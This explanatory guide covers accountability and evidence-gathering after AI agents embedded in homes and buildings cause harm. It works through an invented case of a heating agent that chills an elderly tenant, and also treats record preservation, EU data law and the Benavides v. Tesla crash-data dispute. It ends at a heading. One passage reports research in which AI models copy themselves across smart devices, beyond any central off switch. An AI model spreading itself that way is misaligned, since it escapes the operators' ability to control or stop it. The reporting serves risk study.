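# Accountability for the actions of AI hidden in devices, buildings and public spaces

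## AI that acts unnoticed through devices and buildings

An ambient system is a set of sensors, software, cloud services and actuators that together run part of a physical place without the people in it directly operating them. An actuator is any part that changes the physical world, such as a valve, lock, motor or brake. Examples of ambient systems include heating that shuts off when a flat seems empty, street lights that dim when a road is quiet, and school cameras that alert security staff when software detects a weapon. In a growing number of these systems, an AI component called the embedded agent chooses what to do. It may run in a box on the wall or in a data centre whose owner the people in the building have never heard of.

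It can be hard to work out who is accountable for an accident even when only one machine is involved. *Towards a Unified Model of Accountability Infrastructures* (2016) opens with a cleaning robot that works for an hour in a room containing only a vase, which the owner returns to find in pieces. The robot is the most likely cause, but nobody saw what happened, and only evidence from that hour could settle the question. An ambient system poses the same problem with more machines and several companies that make and run them. Most of those companies are nowhere near the room.

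### A cold flat

In this invented case, an 81-year-old tenant lives in a flat where the landlord has installed automatic heating. A motion sensor, the location of the tenant's phone and a contact sensor on the door indicate whether anyone is at home. A hub, the device or service that connects sensors and actuators to each other and to the cloud, passes these signals to the embedded agent, which runs in the hub vendor's cloud. The agent treats the flat as empty when at least two of the three signals suggest that it is. It interprets no data from the motion sensor as no motion, so a dead sensor produces the same input as an empty room.

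One January night it is −6 °C outside. The tenant is at home, and all three signals are wrong. At 22:14 the agent closes the radiator valve. The valve has no minimum temperature setting, so it does not reopen by itself as the rooms cool. By 08:00 the flat is at 9 °C and the tenant has hypothermia.

| Party | Its part in the case |
|---|---|
| Sensor maker | Made the sensor hardware in the flat |
| Hub and app vendor | Sells the hub and the phone app, and runs the agent in its cloud |
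| Model company | Rents the vendor the AI model that the agent uses |
| Valve maker | Made the motorised radiator valve, without a minimum temperature |
| Landlord | Installed the system |

The tenant chose none of this equipment, and at most tapped through the terms of a phone app.

### From sensor to valve

Closing the valve was a single action with four stages. The sensors in the flat turned physical facts into data, and the sensor maker's design determined what counted as movement. The vendor's hub collected the readings and sent them over the internet. In the vendor's cloud, the agent combined the readings using the rented model and classified the flat as empty. A command then travelled back through the hub to the valve, and the valve maker's motor closed it.

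This is a common arrangement. Norval, Cobbe and Singh (2021), in *Towards an accountable Internet of Things*, describe its general form, in which devices stream data to a machine learning service in the cloud, and the service returns a classification that drives an automated decision. That decision becomes the input of another system, which sends a command to a device. They point out that data can lose its context at each handover, including what anyone knew about its errors and its proper use. In the flat, the valve received an instruction to close without the information that the instruction rested partly on a guess about what silence means.

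Working prototypes already do much of what the invented agent does. *Context-aware LLM-based AI Agents for Human-centered Energy Management Systems in Smart Buildings* (2025) reports on an agent that rescheduled the lighting and air conditioning in a living room for times when it detected no occupants. The paper counts this as successful adaptation, which is right if the room was actually empty. Haddadi (2026), in *HearthNet*, presents a system whose agents run on a hub inside the home and control the devices from there, but send their queries to language models hosted by other companies, so even a "local" agent can depend on an outside supplier for its decisions.

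On 16 September 2026, Google opened early access to a connection that lets outside AI agents, including Anthropic's Claude and OpenClaw, read and control a Google Home (Constantin, 2026, *Google Home opens to Claude, OpenClaw and other AI agents*). A connected agent can access thermostats, doorbells and light bulbs, as well as their activity history. Google blocks agents from unlocking doors and warns of "unexpected or even undesired behaviour". For now, the service is available only to subscribers to a $20-a-month plan in the United States, and installation is difficult enough to deter most of them. But a single home can already have a device made by one company, a hub run by another and an AI model supplied by a third.

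Zou, Yan and colleagues (2026) give some idea in *SmartBench* of how likely an agent is to misread a silent sensor. They built 4,400 samples of normal and abnormal states in a home, such as a humidifier running while the measured humidity keeps falling, and asked 13 language models to pick out the abnormal ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 66.1% of the time when the fault was visible in a single snapshot, and 57.8% when spotting it meant following events over time. Models that recognised a fault often gave the wrong cause. Newer models have since replaced these and may well do better. A better model would help the invented agent little, though, if its designers had already set it to treat a silent sensor as a sign that nobody is there.

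### Accountability, liability and the records behind them

Accountability means settling who is responsible for an event and who owes an explanation of it to whom. Much of the research on algorithms uses the political scientist Mark Bovens's model of accountability. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) summarises it as a relationship between an actor, who owes an account, and a forum, which receives the account and can act on it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) turns this into four questions to answer for each case: who is accountable, for what, to whom, and under which circumstances. In the heating case, the hub vendor might owe an explanation to a court, a regulator and the landlord as its customer, and they would not all ask for the same one.

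Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm, and it can exist without much accountability. For example, an insurer can pay a tenant whose heating stopped without anyone ever explaining why it stopped. Accountability can also exist without much liability, since a company may have to give a regulator a full explanation but owe the tenant nothing.

Both usually depend on attribution, which means linking a harm to the components, people and companies that caused it. Any attribution of the tenant's hypothermia should include the embedded agent, since it sent the command, but the agent cannot be held accountable. Cooper and colleagues repeat a comparison that one of them, Helen Nissenbaum, made in 1996. She likened blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting, which plays a causal part but has no intent. "The AI did it" may be accurate, but it doesn't identify who wrote the rule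 about silent sensors or who fitted a valve with no lower limit.

Attribution requires records, and it is easy to mistake a log for an audit trail. A log is a time-stamped record of events that one component makes automatically. An audit trail is the set of logs and other records that together let an outsider reconstruct and check what a system did. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives a constructed example in which a firm states that a person approves every external email its AI agent sends. For one email, the agent's log shows a confirmation in its chat window. The mail gateway shows that the email was sent, but the server that issues permissions has no permission covering it, which breaks the approval rule under the firm's policy. Someone with only the agent's log would have seen the confirmation and might not have checked further.

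Zhao also distinguishes the integrity of a log from its completeness. Digital signatures can show that nobody altered the entries, but to detect an event that was never recorded, an auditor needs a second record from a different writer. In the flat, an audit trail would compare the hub vendor's log entry, "valve closed, 22:14", with whatever the sensor and the valve recorded themselves. It would also include paperwork, because the valve's lack of a minimum temperature is a design choice that might not appear in a log of that night's events. The tenant's lawyer will want both kinds of record that Chappidi and colleagues distinguish: records *from* a system, which show how it ran, and records *about* it, which show how people commissioned, built and monitored it.

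### Why the injured person starts with so little

A harm like the tenant's is hard to account for because the injured person may not know that an AI acted, the action involved more than one company, and the possible defendants hold the evidence.

If software wrongly classifies a flat as empty in January and turns the heating down without notifying anyone, the tenant may assume the boiler is broken. A doctor treating the tenant for hypothermia has no particular reason to ask about radiator valves. Many of the people affected by ambient systems are tenants, visitors, passers-by or pupils who don't use the systems themselves. In 2025, police handcuffed a pupil at Kenwood High School near Baltimore after a camera system flagged a crisp packet as a gun. Cooper and colleagues list "ownership without liability" among the barriers to accountability, meaning that software companies use terms of service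 to disclaim responsibility to those who click "agree". Bystanders often never accepted any terms, which may help them later in court, but they also have no customer account, no history to look up and perhaps no idea which company to write to.

Even if the tenant does find out, the system has no single owner. Norval and colleagues observe that in connected environments it may be unclear why an action occurred, where the information behind it came from, and even which organisations took part. A developer who builds on another company's cloud model often cannot see how that model works or how reliable it is. Cooper and colleagues call this the problem of many hands and trace it through several layers. No one person in a company makes all the development decisions, separate teams write separate modules, and programs depend on other programs. Hardware adds its own faults, so it can be hard to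 tell whether the code, the machine or the interface between them failed. In the heating case, nearly everyone involved has a reasonable defence, because the valve closed on command, the hub delivered its messages, and the model produced an answer to the question it received. The fault may lie in how these parts fit together, and no company supplied the combination as a product.

The companies that may have to pay also hold the evidence, on their servers and in their files. Norval and colleagues concede that records can become a burden to an organisation because others may use them against it. Chappidi and colleagues surveyed 100 practitioners about record-keeping for accountability. Most of those who had noticed changes in their organisation described them as positive, but *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) points out that some described colleagues who adjusted the timing or content of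 records, put events into favourable categories, or falsified records.

However, the main problem is probably unwitting opacity rather than dishonesty. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) use this term in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* for cases where the people who design and run a system do not think to record what will matter later. A hub vendor that stores every command but does not record that a sensor had stopped sending data has concealed nothing, but the tenant still cannot find out what happened.

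### Reviewability

Norval and colleagues propose reviewability, which means that the companies that build and run a connected system should keep technical and organisational records that let others examine the whole system. The idea comes from English administrative law, which governs decisions by public bodies. Cobbe and colleagues took from that law the view that a decision is a process that starts before anyone decides and includes the consequences. They argue that explanations of a machine learning model leave out much of this process, because problems often start outside the model, in its purpose or the assumptions around it. In the case of the cold flat, for example, even a perfect explanation of why the agent classified the flat as empty would leave out the valve.

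Norval and colleagues applied the approach to systems that span several organisations. The simplest record they want shows that one company used a second company's model and passed the result to a third company's service, which is enough for an investigator to know where to look next. More detailed records cover what data each party processed and why, how it tested its models, and what it knew about the risks. One technique they favour, decision provenance, follows the data into and out of each decision. They want the information to be relevant to the kind of accountability at stake, accurate (which includes complete), proportionate, and comprehensible to the people who will receive it. They do not want companies to record everything. Current home systems do poorly on comprehensibility. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) describes users who have to decipher error logs to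 find out what failed. These users are enthusiasts running open-source software, and an 81-year-old tenant would probably find the task harder.

To show the method at work, Norval and colleagues invent an accident of their own. A car hits a pedestrian at a traffic light in a "smart" city, and the ambulance is slow to come. The investigator's inquiries lead from company to company:

- The car's records show that its object recognition model missed both the red light and the pedestrian. Nobody had updated the model for seven months, and its supplier's documents show that it performed badly in low light.
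- The street was dark because the lighting company's system had dimmed the lamps. It relied on a mapping service, which wrongly reported that no people or vehicles were there.
- The mapping company had released a faulty update. The same bad data fed the emergency dispatch system, which rated the area low-risk and moved ambulances away from it.

A bad software release thus reached the pedestrian by two separate routes, and nobody could have seen this from a single company's log. The example shows convincingly why records have to be linked across companies. It is weaker evidence that they would be, because in Norval and colleagues' scenario the carmaker's contracts oblige its suppliers to keep records, and everyone the investigator approaches cooperates. Neither is guaranteed in the heating case. The reasons they give companies for keeping records are mostly self-interested. Good records help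 to find faults, to show compliance with the law, and sometimes to clear a firm that made the right choices.

They acknowledge that record-keeping puts a load on small devices and is itself a form of surveillance. In the tenant's flat, the records that would explain the closed valve also show when an elderly person is at home. Brandes adds that reviewability is a method for deciding what to record and doesn't specify a format, so two companies could both follow it in good faith and still produce records that nobody can match up. Some events will remain unexplained whatever is recorded. *Towards a Unified Model of Accountability Infrastructures* accepts that in complex environments "We do not know" may sometimes be the best answer available.

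## Identify the systems involved and secure their records

In the first days after a harm, an investigator has to find out which devices, accounts and companies were involved and preserve their records. These jobs have to be done at the same time, because a device can overwrite its memory while people are still working out who made it. In the cold flat, the person most likely to destroy evidence is a heating engineer who resets the hub and fits a new sensor on the first morning. The engineer would be right to restore the heating, but should photograph the old parts first and keep them.

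### Listing the devices, accounts and companies

The inventory starts with a physical inspection. The investigator photographs every device, including its indicator lights, wiring, labels and serial number, before anyone moves it or presses a button. Small sensors are easy to miss, and many connect to the hub by short-range radio rather than Wi-Fi. The hub's app usually lists the devices that report to it, often with their software versions, and shows who holds the account. In rented housing, the account holder may be the landlord or an installer who set up the whole block under one login.

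Network traffic can reveal what the inspection missed. The router keeps a list of connected equipment, and a recording of its traffic shows which outside servers each device contacts, when, and how much data it sends. Encryption normally hides the content, and the recording starts only after the harm. The addresses in it often belong to a cloud company that rents servers to thousands of businesses. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) describes AI services as consolidating around Amazon, Microsoft and Google, any of which may appear at several points in one supply chain. Finding that a hub sends data to Amazon's servers therefore doesn't show whose software received it.

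Paperwork can supply some of the missing information. The landlord should have an installation invoice, and the app has terms of service and a privacy notice. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company that processes personal data for a customer to get the customer's authorisation before bringing in a subcontractor, so many vendors publish a list of their subcontractors. The investigator also needs update histories, because the software may have changed since that night. An app may show when a device last updated its firmware, the software stored inside it. A model in the vendor's cloud can change without leaving any trace in the flat, so only the vendor or the model company can establish which version was running at 22:14.

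Even a careful inventory tends to miss the companies furthest along the supply chain, a limit that Cobbe and colleagues call the accountability horizon. A company generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those companies deal with, but may be unable to find out about anyone further away. One of their examples is a home thermostat that uses data from a national weather service, which takes readings from thermometers that other people own. If one of those thermometers were faulty, the thermostat's maker might not know it existed. The investigator has to ask each company which others it relies on, then ask those companies the same question.

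The chain can also change from one run to the next. Cobbe and colleagues describe a video service that, when it detects a face, sends a request to a separate recognition service, which may then trigger a third company's system to raise an alert. If no face appears, the other two systems are not used. A diagram of the vendor's system shows only where data could go, so the investigator also needs to find out which route it took on the night. Investigators have little published material to check the answers against. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes the documentation of relationships between companies in these chains as relatively underdeveloped.

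Companies give language models standing instructions, called system prompts, which the model receives along with the user's data. *Position is Power* (2025) points out that each company in the chain can add a prompt and sees only the one it wrote. The rule that a silent sensor means no motion could be in the hub vendor's code or in its prompt, and the model company may have added instructions that the vendor has never read. The investigator should ask both companies for their prompts.

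An inventory of the companies involved is more useful if it also records each one's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent the harm. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) argues for allocating responsibility on these grounds. To fill in these columns, the investigator will need test reports, customer complaints and support tickets, and can secure them early, while they still exist. The same paper warns that suppliers often keep what they know about risks to themselves, and that some risks arise only when several companies' technologies interact. No supplier's file will describe a risk of this second kind, and an empty column is weak evidence that the company did nothing wrong.

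### Agent identifiers and uninvited software

Alan Chan and colleagues proposed in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) that each running instance of an AI system carry an identifier, much as an individual aircraft does. The identifier would lead to information about that instance and others of its kind. One aim is to help investigators who may not know whom to investigate after an incident. In the flat, the command to close the valve would arrive with an identifier for the agent that sent it, and the tenant's lawyer could look up the company operating that agent. For this to work, the valve or the hub would have to store the identifier, and someone would have to keep the register accurate.

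Identifiers also depend on operators being willing to label their agents, and the software acting through a device may not come from the device's maker. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), an Anthropic research post dated 12 October, warns that small models may be months away from copying themselves across cheap connected devices such as smart ovens and Android TV boxes. In the tests, a model with 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware. A model that spread this way would have no central off switch, and the number of copies might double every few days.

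The full sequence is harder than the individual steps. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) describes a simulated network of eight machines in which GLM-5.2, a larger open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials. Smaller models could not complete the sequence, though the researchers expected them to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026. Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of Rocky Linux, objected that the researchers had told the programs to spread and had left the target machines without passwords. Both points weaken the experiment as a forecast, but they matter less to an investigator, who only has to consider whether someone could have put other software on a particular device.

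Ordinary malware is already a good reason to check for that. Mirai, which took over hundreds of thousands of cameras, routers and similar devices in 2016, ran only in working memory, so restarting a device erased both the malware and the evidence of it. An examiner can compare the installed firmware with the maker's own copy and look for running programs and connections that the maker cannot explain. In the heating case, it is far more likely that the vendor's agent did what its designers set it to do. But the check may be impossible later, and without it the vendor could blame an intruder whom nobody can rule out.

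### Where the records lie and how long they last

Reviews of IoT forensics, the recovery of evidence from connected devices, commonly divide the work between the device, the network and the cloud. *A Survey on the Internet of Things (IoT) Forensics* (Stoyanova et al., 2020) describes evidence that survives only briefly on small devices, proprietary formats that differ between manufacturers, and cloud servers in other countries. Phones also hold useful copies of a home system's data. *Digital forensic approaches for Amazon Alexa ecosystem* (Chung, Park and Lee, 2017) combines data from the cloud with traces left by the companion app and web browsers on users' devices.

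| Place | What it may hold | What destroys it |
|---|---|---|
| Device's working memory | Running programs, open connections, readings not yet sent | Loss of power |
| Device's storage chip | Firmware, settings, error codes, remains of deleted files | Normal use, updates, resets |
| Hub | List of devices, messages to and from each one | A rolling limit, often of days or weeks |
| Phone | Notifications, app history, location | Reinstalling the app, replacing the phone |
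| Vendor's cloud | Commands, the agent's inputs and outputs, software versions | The vendor's deletion schedule, closing the account |
| Router and internet provider | Times and addresses of connections | Restarting the router, the provider's deletion schedule |

Retention limits can be short. Home Assistant, a widely used open-source program for running a home hub, keeps detailed history for ten days unless the owner changes the setting. An 81-year-old patient can easily spend longer than that in hospital, so the records could be deleted before they return home.

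Switching a device off erases its working memory within seconds or minutes, including any program that ran only there. When the device starts up again, it writes new entries to its storage, and may contact its maker for an update and clear deleted data from its memory chip. Clearing that data can destroy files that were still recoverable, because deleting a file usually removes only the reference to it. The contents remain until the chip reuses or erases the space, which it can do on its own whenever it has power.

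A factory reset on a device with encrypted storage may discard the key, which leaves everything on the chip unreadable. Removing a device from its account can also delete its history in the cloud. An update can overwrite logs, and it replaces the software version that an expert would need to test. Updates are particularly hard to handle because a conscientious vendor that hears of an accident will want to fix the fault quickly in every home it serves.

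A device that is off should stay off until a specialist has copied its storage. Unplugging a running device erases any evidence in its working memory. Disconnecting it from the internet prevents updates and remote deletion, but also stops it from uploading records that exist nowhere else. For most home equipment, a sensible order is to photograph it, export the history from the app and the hub, ask the vendor to suspend updates, and only then disconnect it. A battery-powered sensor needs attention sooner, because a flat battery may be the fault in question and somebody will want to replace it.

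### The collision snapshot in *Benavides v. Tesla*

The best-documented dispute over records of this kind followed a crash in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, when he dropped his phone and bent down to pick it up. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

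Immediately after the crash, at 21:14, the car uploaded a "collision snapshot" to Tesla's servers, which included what its cameras had detected. Citing court documents, Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* that Tesla's system automatically confirmed receipt and the car then marked its own copy for deletion, as Teslas normally do. After that, only Tesla had an easily accessible copy.

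Within weeks, Corporal David Riso of the Florida Highway Patrol tried to get the data. According to Electrek's *Tesla withheld data, lied, and misdirected police and plaintiffs to avoid blame*, which draws on the trial transcripts and is openly hostile to the company, he asked a Tesla lawyer whether he needed a subpoena. The lawyer told him a letter would do and advised him what to put in it. Riso wrote the letter as advised and received call logs and other data from the car's entertainment system, along with a copy of the owner's manual.

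In June 2019 Riso took two computers from the wreck to a Tesla service centre, one from the central screen and one from Autopilot. A technician told him the data was corrupted. The technician later swore that he had never powered on the Autopilot computer, but Tesla withdrew that testimony after finding evidence that contradicted it. If the computer did start up, that put the snapshot at risk. Alan Moore, an engineer who testified for the injured side, explained that powering it on launches automatic processes, which can include software updates, in the same memory that held the deleted file.

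Tesla maintained for years that it did not have the snapshot. In 2024, while preparing for trial without it, the plaintiffs' lawyers made a last attempt to find it and recovered the two computers from the Highway Patrol, which had kept them for five years. Tesla suggested powering on the Autopilot computer to see what it held. The plaintiffs' adviser, a hacker known as greentheonly who specialises in damaged Teslas, strongly opposed this, and the two sides eventually agreed terms for a forensic copy instead. That October, the hacker opened the copy and within minutes found key data marked for deletion and confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot.

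Tesla then had to explain why it had not found its own file. According to an order of 14 April 2025 from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida (2025), Tesla said that it indexes each incoming package by the identification number of the car's Autopilot computer, then splits it into files that it indexes by trip. Staff can search by either number, which sounds routine. Tesla's lawyer, Joel Smith, said the company had been "clumsy" and called the episode a "ridiculous perfect storm". He told the jury that Tesla would never have hidden the data, because it helped Tesla's case. The plaintiffs' lawyers called the failure intentional. Judge Beth Bloom did not find "sufficient evidence" of that, but she ordered Tesla to reimburse what the plaintiffs had spent on retrieving the data.

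Accounts disagree about what happened to the server copy. Thadani and Siddiqui cite testimony from a manager on the Autopilot team that someone at Tesla had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" it. Electrek reports that Tesla produced the untouched file in May 2025, with access logs showing that it had been on the server since 18:16 Pacific time, two minutes after the crash. Since Tesla splits each package into several files, one copy may have been deleted while another survived. Either way, the plaintiffs needed the hardware the police had kept to prove that Tesla had received the file.

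Both sides then relied on the recovered data. It showed that the car had detected a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian at about 116 feet, and had plotted a path through the parked truck. Moore also found that the car's map marked the area as restricted for Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, and that there was no record of a warning to take over. Smith argued that the video showed McGee had plenty of time to react. A car at 62 mph covers 170 feet in a little under two seconds, so his argument depends on what an attentive driver could have seen from further back.

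The jury reached its decision on 1 August 2025, according to Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict* (2025). It found Tesla 33% at fault, which made the company's share about $43 million of roughly $129 million in compensation. It added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter, bringing Tesla's total to $243 million. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs. Tesla asked the court to throw out the verdict or order a new trial, and in its motion called the dispute over the data an "irrelevant issue". An unnamed person familiar with the company's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute had probably affected the verdict significantly.

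Judge Bloom upheld the judgment on 20 February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. On 9 July the attorneys general of those three states asked the court to overturn the judgment, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation Tesla owes (about $129 million). Business groups filed a brief the same day, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) page, which lists the appeal as pending.

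Crash data can help the manufacturer. A Tesla Model 3 crashed into a family's home in Texas and killed a 76-year-old grandmother. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that the National Transportation Safety Board, the US federal accident investigator, found in 2026 that the driver had fully pressed the accelerator, which "overrode" Autopilot. No bystander could have seen how far down the pedal was, so a finding that precise almost certainly rests on the car's own data. Without that data, it would have been the driver's word against the manufacturer's. A company that expects its product to be wrongly blamed has as much reason as an injured person to preserve the first hours of data.

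### Obtaining records from the companies that hold them

The first formal step is a preservation letter, which tells a company that a claim is likely and asks it not to destroy specified records. It costs almost nothing and should go out the same day to every company in the inventory, including those that may turn out to have done nothing. Riso's experience is a good reason to write it without the recipient's help. The letter should describe records by what they contain ("everything the device sent to you between these times") and by any name the company uses for them. It should also quote serial numbers, account names and exact times with the time zone. Tesla's indexes show why the numbers matter. Finally, it should ask the company to suspend automatic deletion, keep a copy of the software version that was running, and confirm in writing what it has found.

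In the United States, parties must preserve relevant evidence once they can reasonably foresee a lawsuit, and a party that has received the letter will find it hard to deny that it could foresee one. Many European legal systems have no equally broad duty, but in some, such as those of France and Germany, a judge can appoint an expert to secure evidence before anyone has filed a claim.

Individuals in the EU can also use Article 15 of the GDPR, which entitles them to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. The copy is normally free and due within one month, which the company can extend by two more for complex requests. Readings that show when someone was at home are personal data, and so is the agent's conclusion that the tenant was out. The request can also help with the inventory, because Cobbe and colleagues note that the EU's Court of Justice has ruled that people have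 the right to know who received their data. A company that doesn't know who the recipients were can name categories of recipient instead. This is much less useful, and it is quite likely to happen at the accountability horizon.

Article 18 of the GDPR is less well known and may be more urgent. If a company no longer needs someone's personal data but that person needs it for a legal claim, they can require the company to keep it and do nothing else with it. A tenant whose records are approaching their deletion date can use this right like a preservation letter, and a regulator can enforce it.

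The EU Data Act covers data from connected products whether or not it is personal. Since 12 September 2025, a product's user has been able to demand the data generated by its use, and the information needed to interpret it, from whichever company holds it. The company must provide the data free of charge and in a machine-readable form, and the user can have it sent directly to someone else, such as an expert. Products that reach the market after 12 September 2026 must also be designed to make their data accessible. Before a sale or rental, the customer should receive a description of what data the product generates, whether the data is stored on the device or on a server, and for how long. This description largely shows what records exist and where they are kept, and the landlord may have a copy.

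In the flat, each law covers some information that the other misses. The Data Act gives rights to the user, meaning the product's owner or someone with a contractual right to use it. The landlord clearly qualifies, but whether the tenant does depends on the tenancy agreement. The Act covers raw data such as sensor readings and valve positions, but its recitals exclude information that a company has inferred from them, which probably includes the classification of the flat as empty. The GDPR covers that inference because it is about the tenant, but it helps little with the valve's firmware. The Data Act also exempts many small manufacturers and protects some trade secrets, and neither law can recover data that a company has already deleted.

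The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments the European Commission proposed in November 2025, may narrow both laws. It would give companies more grounds to refuse Data Act requests that expose trade secrets. It would also let them refuse GDPR requests from people who abuse the right of access for purposes other than protecting their data. A company facing a claim could try to describe a request from the tenant's lawyer as this kind of abuse. Anyone preparing a request should check how much of the package is in force.

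Once a lawsuit has begun, courts can compel disclosure. In the United States, lawyers can subpoena companies that are not parties to the case, such as the owner of a data centre, and a federal statute lets people involved in foreign proceedings ask a US court for evidence held in the US. In the EU, the new Product Liability Directive lets courts order disclosure. According to Electrek, the snapshot in *Benavides* was finally produced because of subpoenaed server logs and a looming hearing on sanctions.

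Sanctions for losing evidence are milder than many people expect. Rule 37(e) of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies when a party should have kept electronic information but lost it by failing to take reasonable steps to preserve it, and it can't be restored or replaced. The judge can then order whatever is necessary to cure the harm to the other side. Severe penalties, such as telling the jury to presume that the evidence was unfavourable or deciding the case outright, are available only if the judge or jury finds that the party intended to deprive its opponent of the evidence. According to the ruling in *Matthew Enterprise, Inc. v. Chrysler Group LLC*, the rule's drafters were worried by the "excessive effort and money" going into preservation under inconsistent standards. In that case, a car dealer had discarded its old messages while changing email providers. The judge agreed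 to sanction the dealer, but not in the way Chrysler proposed.

Some parties lose their whole case because they failed to preserve records. Orrick's *Spoliation by Self-Driving Startup Leads to Terminating Sanctions* (2020) describes a dispute between two companies developing self-driving cars, WeRide and AllRide. The night before a hearing, AllRide told the court that it had left an automatic deletion setting switched on, which had destroyed emails across the company. The judge struck out its defence and those of two individual defendants, and all three lost by default. Courts can also penalise parties for withholding documents. CleanTechnica (2025) reports that on 23 October 2025 a Florida judge sanctioned Tesla for "deliberate disregard" of two disclosure orders from 2023. Some coverage links the sanction to *Benavides*, but Electrek treats it as part of a different lawsuit.

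### Records to request in the heating case

The tenant's lawyer should request records from several weeks before the January night up to the date of the request. The motion sensor may have stopped reporting long before that night, and the system may have been updated or repaired after the harm.

| Holder | Records | First route |
|---|---|---|
| The flat | Sensors, hub and valve with their batteries, photographs, the router's device list | Physical custody, with the landlord's agreement |
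| Tenant | Phone, app history, location settings and notifications | Copy made by an expert |
| Sensor maker | Firmware version, known faults, what the sensor transmits when it fails or its battery runs low | Preservation letter |
| Hub and app vendor | All messages from the three sensors with arrival times, each sensor's last contact, the agent's inputs and classification, the 22:14 command and any reply, the rule on silent sensors, system prompts, software versions, alerts sent or suppressed, complaints about similar events | GDPR and Data Act requests, preservation letter |
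| Model company | Model version on the night, its own instructions to the model, its record of the vendor's request and the answer, guidance on suitable uses | Preservation letter, GDPR request if it kept the tenant's data |
| Valve maker | Commands received and valve positions if stored, firmware version, design documents on the missing minimum temperature | Data Act request through the landlord, preservation letter |
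| Landlord | Installation invoice and settings, account access history, data description received before purchase, maintenance visits, reports from other tenants | Preservation letter, GDPR request |
| Internet provider | Outages and connection times that night | Request from the account holder |
| Ambulance service and hospital | Times, body temperature, any note of the temperature in the flat | GDPR request |

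## Reconstruct what happened, in order

The investigator receives the records from the flat as separate files, each with its own clock, format and names for things. To build one timeline, they have to correct the clocks, match entries that describe the same event, and work out which events led to others. In the heating case, correcting the clocks alone reverses the order of the two most important entries.

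### Correct the clocks

The motion sensor went silent at 22:13:50, 15 seconds before the cloud log shows the command to close the valve going out at 22:14:05. The hub log puts the silence at 22:14:30, but the hub's clock was running 40 seconds fast. Without that correction, the command appears to have come first, and the vendor could reasonably argue that the dead sensor is irrelevant because its silence couldn't have contributed to the command.

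An investigator can measure an error like this from messages that both machines logged. Suppose the hub sent a routine status message at 22:12:40.0 by its own clock, and the cloud received it at 22:12:00.2 by the cloud's clock. The cloud replied at 22:12:00.3, and the hub received the reply at 22:12:40.5. The first message makes the hub look 39.8 seconds fast, and the reply makes it look 40.2 seconds fast. Travel time distorts the two figures in opposite directions, so the best estimate is their average, 40.0 seconds. The messages spent 0.4 seconds travelling in total, so the estimate can be wrong by at most half of that, 0.2 seconds. The silence comes before the command as long as the hub was more than 25 seconds fast, so an error that small doesn't change their order.

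The measurement of the clock's error has to come from messages sent close to the event. A cheap quartz clock can drift by a second or two a day, and a device that reaches a time server usually corrects its clock at once. If someone restarted the hub the next morning, messages sent after that may show no error. The timeline should show both the original and corrected times so the other side's expert can redo the calculation.

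Systems also differ in whether a timestamp records when an event happened, when the system received a report of it, or when it wrote the entry. A sensor's silence is especially hard to date because a hub can detect it only when an expected message fails to arrive. If this hub waits ten minutes before marking a sensor as silent, its entry at 22:13:50 means that the last reading arrived at about 22:03:50 and the sensor could have failed at any time after that. The entry is still important because it shows that one part of the vendor's system had marked the sensor as silent before another part treated the room as empty.

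Some of the order can be worked out without clocks. A machine can't receive a message before another machine has sent it, so if the timeline shows the valve responding to a command before the cloud sent it, the timeline contains a mistake.

### Match entries that describe the same event

Once the clocks agree, the investigator has to work out which log entries belong to the same chain of events. This is easy if the system gives each chain an identifier at the start and every component copies it into its own log. Large websites have done this for years, and a published standard, W3C Trace Context, defines how one company's service can pass the identifier to another's. Home Assistant, the open-source hub program, gives each event an identifier and can also store the identifier of the event that triggered it.

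In the flat, the agent's decision would get a new identifier. The cloud would attach this identifier to the command, and the hub would log it. The identifier might not travel beyond the hub. Zigbee, a common radio standard for sensors and valves, numbers its commands from 0 to 255 and then starts again, so the hub would need to record which radio message carried which command.

Many vendors have not used shared identifiers. *Fear and Logging in the Internet of Things* (Wang, Hassan and colleagues, 2018) examined the activity logs of several home platforms and found none sufficient to diagnose an attack. The log of one platform, Iris, could show that a camera had detected motion at 11:13 and that a light came on at 11:14, but nothing linked the two entries, so a reader could not tell from the log why the light came on.

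Without identifiers, an investigator has to match entries by device, content and time. This is usually reliable in a single flat with one valve. In a block of forty flats on one landlord account, several valves may close within a few seconds on a cold night, and a command to one flat can look like a command to another. Retries also make matching harder, because a hub that gets no reply may send the same command again and log it twice. Before relying on a match, the investigator should check whether any other entry fits equally well, and say so in the timeline if one does.

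### Read the graph backwards from the valve

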